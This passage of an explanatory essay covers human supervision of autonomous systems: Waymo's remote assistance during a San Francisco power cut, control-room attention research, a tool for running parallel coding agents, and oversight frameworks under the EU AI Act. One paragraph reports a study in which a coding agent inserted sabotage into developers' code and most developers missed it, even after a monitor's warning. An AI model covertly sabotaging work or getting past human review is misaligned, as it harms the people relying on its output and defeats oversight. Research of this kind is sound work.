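SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on after 96 per cent of these stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve.

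The overload also affected people trying to clear the streets. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo blamed the slow hotline answers on the same surge in requests. SFMTA cautions that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

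Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, but this ratio doesn't measure fan-out because the staff don't continuously monitor any cars. They answer questions that the cars send, and the car's software can reject the answer.

Calculating the fan-out requires knowing how often the cars need help. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose this. If each answer took 30 seconds, one person could serve 43 cars only if each car went at least 21 minutes between requests and no requests overlapped.

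A sudden surge would overwhelm such an arrangement. If all 829 cars had sent one request at the same moment, and 70 people had done nothing but answer them at 30 seconds each, the last car would have waited about six minutes for its answer. The requests didn't actually all arrive together, but the same staff also supported other cities.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car could have worked as designed while the fleet produced more requests than the staff could answer. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were blocking one another. Staff who help each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

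Waymo has since changed the software so that it can tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The change removes the cause of December's surge, but also a human check that Waymo had originally added out of caution. It wouldn't help if something else affected many cars at once, such as an earthquake that blocked many streets.

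After the power cut, Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). California had already passed one such rule, which requires companies from July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. To meet that limit in an emergency, a company needs either enough staff for the busiest hour or a separate team that doesn't handle requests from cars.

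Remote workers' answers have to be correct as well as fast. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a case in which a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car's ability to reject bad advice didn't prevent the mistake.

### Moving between the whole picture and one vehicle

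Answering requests is only part of what staff do in most traffic control centres, where they also watch for problems that nobody has reported. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, compared this work in Swedish air, sea and rail traffic. Eight experienced operators helped them reconstruct one difficult but fairly ordinary situation for each kind of traffic, in which the operator noticed a problem late:

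- In the air traffic case, two aircraft were heading too close to each other. A conflict detection tool had already displayed this, but the controller hadn't noticed.
- In the shipping case, a vessel missed a turn and headed for shallow water. The operator had to contact the ships involved to work out what was happening, and could only advise them.
- In the rail case, the operator overlooked a signal that should have been green. The train driver stopped and telephoned.

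The researchers identified a level of attention between watching all the traffic and dealing with one vehicle. At this level, the operator treats a group of vehicles, or a vehicle and its surroundings, as one problem, such as two converging aircraft. The researchers call this a "process-in-focus". The main difficulty in all three cases was shifting between general monitoring and a process-in-focus. Operators who concentrate on one problem may miss the start of another, but if they keep scanning, they may not solve the first in time.

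The distinction helps explain what went wrong in San Francisco. Several taxis blocking the same junction are a single process-in-focus, but a system that sends staff requests from one car at a time splits it into separate problems.

Lundberg and colleagues doubt that more alarms or brighter symbols would be enough, because the conflict tool in the air traffic case had already displayed the problem. If automation took over general monitoring completely, the operator would no longer need to divide attention in the same way, but would have to build up situation awareness from scratch for each new problem. The automation would also have to detect every kind of problem.

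The study relied on workshops rather than observation, so its timings are approximate. It includes only one case for each of the three kinds of traffic, so it shows that the same difficulty can arise in all of them, but not how often.

Another approach is to make each vehicle easier to monitor. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest that vibrates on the side a hazard is coming from. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone, using screens alone, the vest alone, or both. Up to three other vehicles approached theirs at 15 metres a second. Each participant did three trials in each of the six conditions and rated their own awareness and workload.

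Participants reported better awareness with the vest, with or without screens, than with screens alone, and they reported no increase in workload. They found the drone harder to monitor than the car. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions on one level around the car.

The vest may have had an unfair advantage because it indicated where the hazards were, while people using only the screens had to find them in four camera views. A real system would first have to detect the hazards itself. The ratings also measure how aware people felt, which may differ from what they knew. Each person monitored one vehicle for a short time, so the experiment can't show whether a vest would let someone supervise more. A person responsible for ten cars would also need to know which car the vibration referred to.

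### Running several coding agents

Programmers who supervise several AI agents face a similar problem, though their agents can usually wait without endangering anyone. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 14 experienced users at Microsoft Research described how they work. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. Each person's maximum ranged from three to eight, except for one who had delegated small, separate tasks to 20 cloud sessions.

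The supervisors looked for four signs that an agent needed them: it had finished, it had a question, it had hit an error, or it was taking unusually long. Questions and errors needed the quickest response but were the signs they missed most often. Some returned to a session and found that the agent had been waiting for an answer the whole time.

If someone can handle at most three sessions, the fan-out formula implies that each agent runs for about twice as long as it needs attention. More capable agents can run for longer, but their work may also take longer to check. An agent that runs for 10 minutes and needs 5 minutes of checking gives a fan-out of 3, and so does one that runs for an hour and needs half an hour of checking. The number of agents per person rises only if checking time falls relative to running time.

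Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to reduce the work of keeping track. It has three parts:

- A planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, and suggests which to run together.
- A logger records what each agent does, and language models produce summaries of different lengths.
- A dashboard shows each task as a card under "Done", "Running Now" or "Next". A card turns yellow and blinks when its agent has a question, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished.

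Sixteen of the company's researchers and engineers tried ParallelPilot. All had run agents in parallel before, but most were fairly new to doing so. Each had 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with ParallelPilot, and another 20 minutes for six tasks on a similar project with ordinary tools. The study varied the order of the tools and which project went with which tool.

| Result | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
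|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Participants completed tasks 63 per cent faster and said keeping track took less effort. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The dashboard showed them when to look at an agent, but they still had to work out whether its code was right.

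The tool would probably help less in ordinary work than it did in the experiment, because participants didn't have to review the code or merge it into a larger project. Reviewing and merging may limit the number of agents one person can supervise more than keeping track of them does. The tasks were also short, and the people who designed the tool ran the experiment.

### Do people check what their agents do?

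Fan-out assumes that the supervisor's attention is effective. If people approve an agent's work without reading it, interaction time falls and the calculated fan-out rises, but supervision gets worse. It is therefore important to know how often people approve, interrupt or ignore their agents.

Before the ParallelPilot experiment, 11 of the 16 participants said they missed changes in an agent's status, and 10 said they were unsure when to intervene. A company could get better data than these self-reports by logging how long each person had a change open before approving it and how often later tests found a fault in the changes they approved.

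An experiment that Long and colleagues cite suggests that many people don't check an agent's work enough. More than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage into their software, and 94 per cent failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring program displayed an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. The most common reason for missing it was that they had barely reviewed the code. This resembles the complacency that psychologists found in earlier experiments with automation, though deliberate sabotage is probably harder to spot than an ordinary mistake.

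The agents' speed makes checking harder. Long and colleagues cite another estimate that coding agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while someone concentrating can read 20 to 40. One person therefore can't read everything that even one agent writes at full speed.

### Which control-room practices carry over

Some of the practices that help control room staff coordinate have a counterpart in tools such as ParallelPilot, but others don't.

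| Practice in control rooms | Counterpart with coding agents | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding a problem flight strip out of line | A card that blinks when an agent has a question | A signal from an agent that has made a mistake without detecting it |
| Crossing out old entries but leaving them legible | Logs of each agent's actions | Time to read them, or certainty that a summary is accurate |
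| Waiting for a good moment to interrupt | Questions that stay on the dashboard until someone answers | An agent that can tell how busy the person is |
| Pointing out something a colleague has missed | A second agent that checks the first | Assurance that both won't make the same mistake |
| Overhearing a colleague's calls | None in ParallelPilot | A way to follow an agent's work while looking at something else |

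Overhearing is the hardest to replace. The Underground assistant could listen to the Controller while doing other work, but a coding agent works silently, so its supervisor has to stop reading one agent's output to look at another's.

Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* that an AI system could keep remote operators informed through unobtrusive notifications or sounds that seem to come from different directions. They had in mind ports where AI schedules ships and cranes, and they haven't tested the idea. NASA's voice loops give it some support, but flight controllers knew what to expect on each loop. Someone whose agents do a different job every hour would have little idea what was normal.

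Waymo's staff also can't point out a problem that a car's software has missed, because they see the car only when it sends a request. One person can support far more machines by answering requests than by watching for mistakes, so a fan-out figure means little unless it is clear which job the person is doing.

### When does supervision count as oversight?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

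One framework separates the task layer, where people and AI do the work, from the oversight layer, where people supervise it. Oversight can happen at several speeds. Suppose an AI agent directs aircraft. A controller who overrides a bad instruction provides real-time oversight. Engineers who study a month of the agent's instructions and then correct a recurring fault provide systemic oversight, and an official who checks that the operating company follows the rules provides compliance oversight.

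By this definition, Waymo's remote staff mostly belong to the task layer when they answer a car's request for guidance. They help it drive but don't monitor it for mistakes. Waymo may still oversee its cars well through engineers who analyse their driving afterwards. This analysis can prevent later failures, but it comes too late to move a car that is already blocking an ambulance.

The framework also distinguishes three increasingly demanding goals for the person: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results with the AI than either could alone. A company may show that its staff can take over from a car without showing that they can detect its errors.

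In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often hides such differences. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their products' environmental benefits. The controller in a control loop sends instructions back to the machine, but in everyday speech a person "in the loop" only receives information. Calling someone a "human in the loop" can therefore imply that they control a system when they only receive reports from it.

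In a review of more than 100 studies, people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is good evidence against assuming that adding a person improves decisions. A person might still prevent a rare disaster, since average accuracy could fall slightly even as the worst errors disappear.

Wilson and colleagues propose studying what the people in these loops actually do, through surveys of how often they override an AI and ethnographic studies that draw on ethnomethodology. For example, an observer in a remote assistance centre could record what staff look at before they answer a car's request, and whether they ever refuse to confirm that it is safe to go.

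The European Union's AI Act makes oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as AI safety components in the management of road traffic or electricity supply. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
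- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. But a person with a stop button for each of 40 agents still needs enough time to work out which one to stop. An employer could test whether the person has enough time by introducing faults into several agents at once during an exercise and counting how many the person catches in time.

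The requirement has not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.
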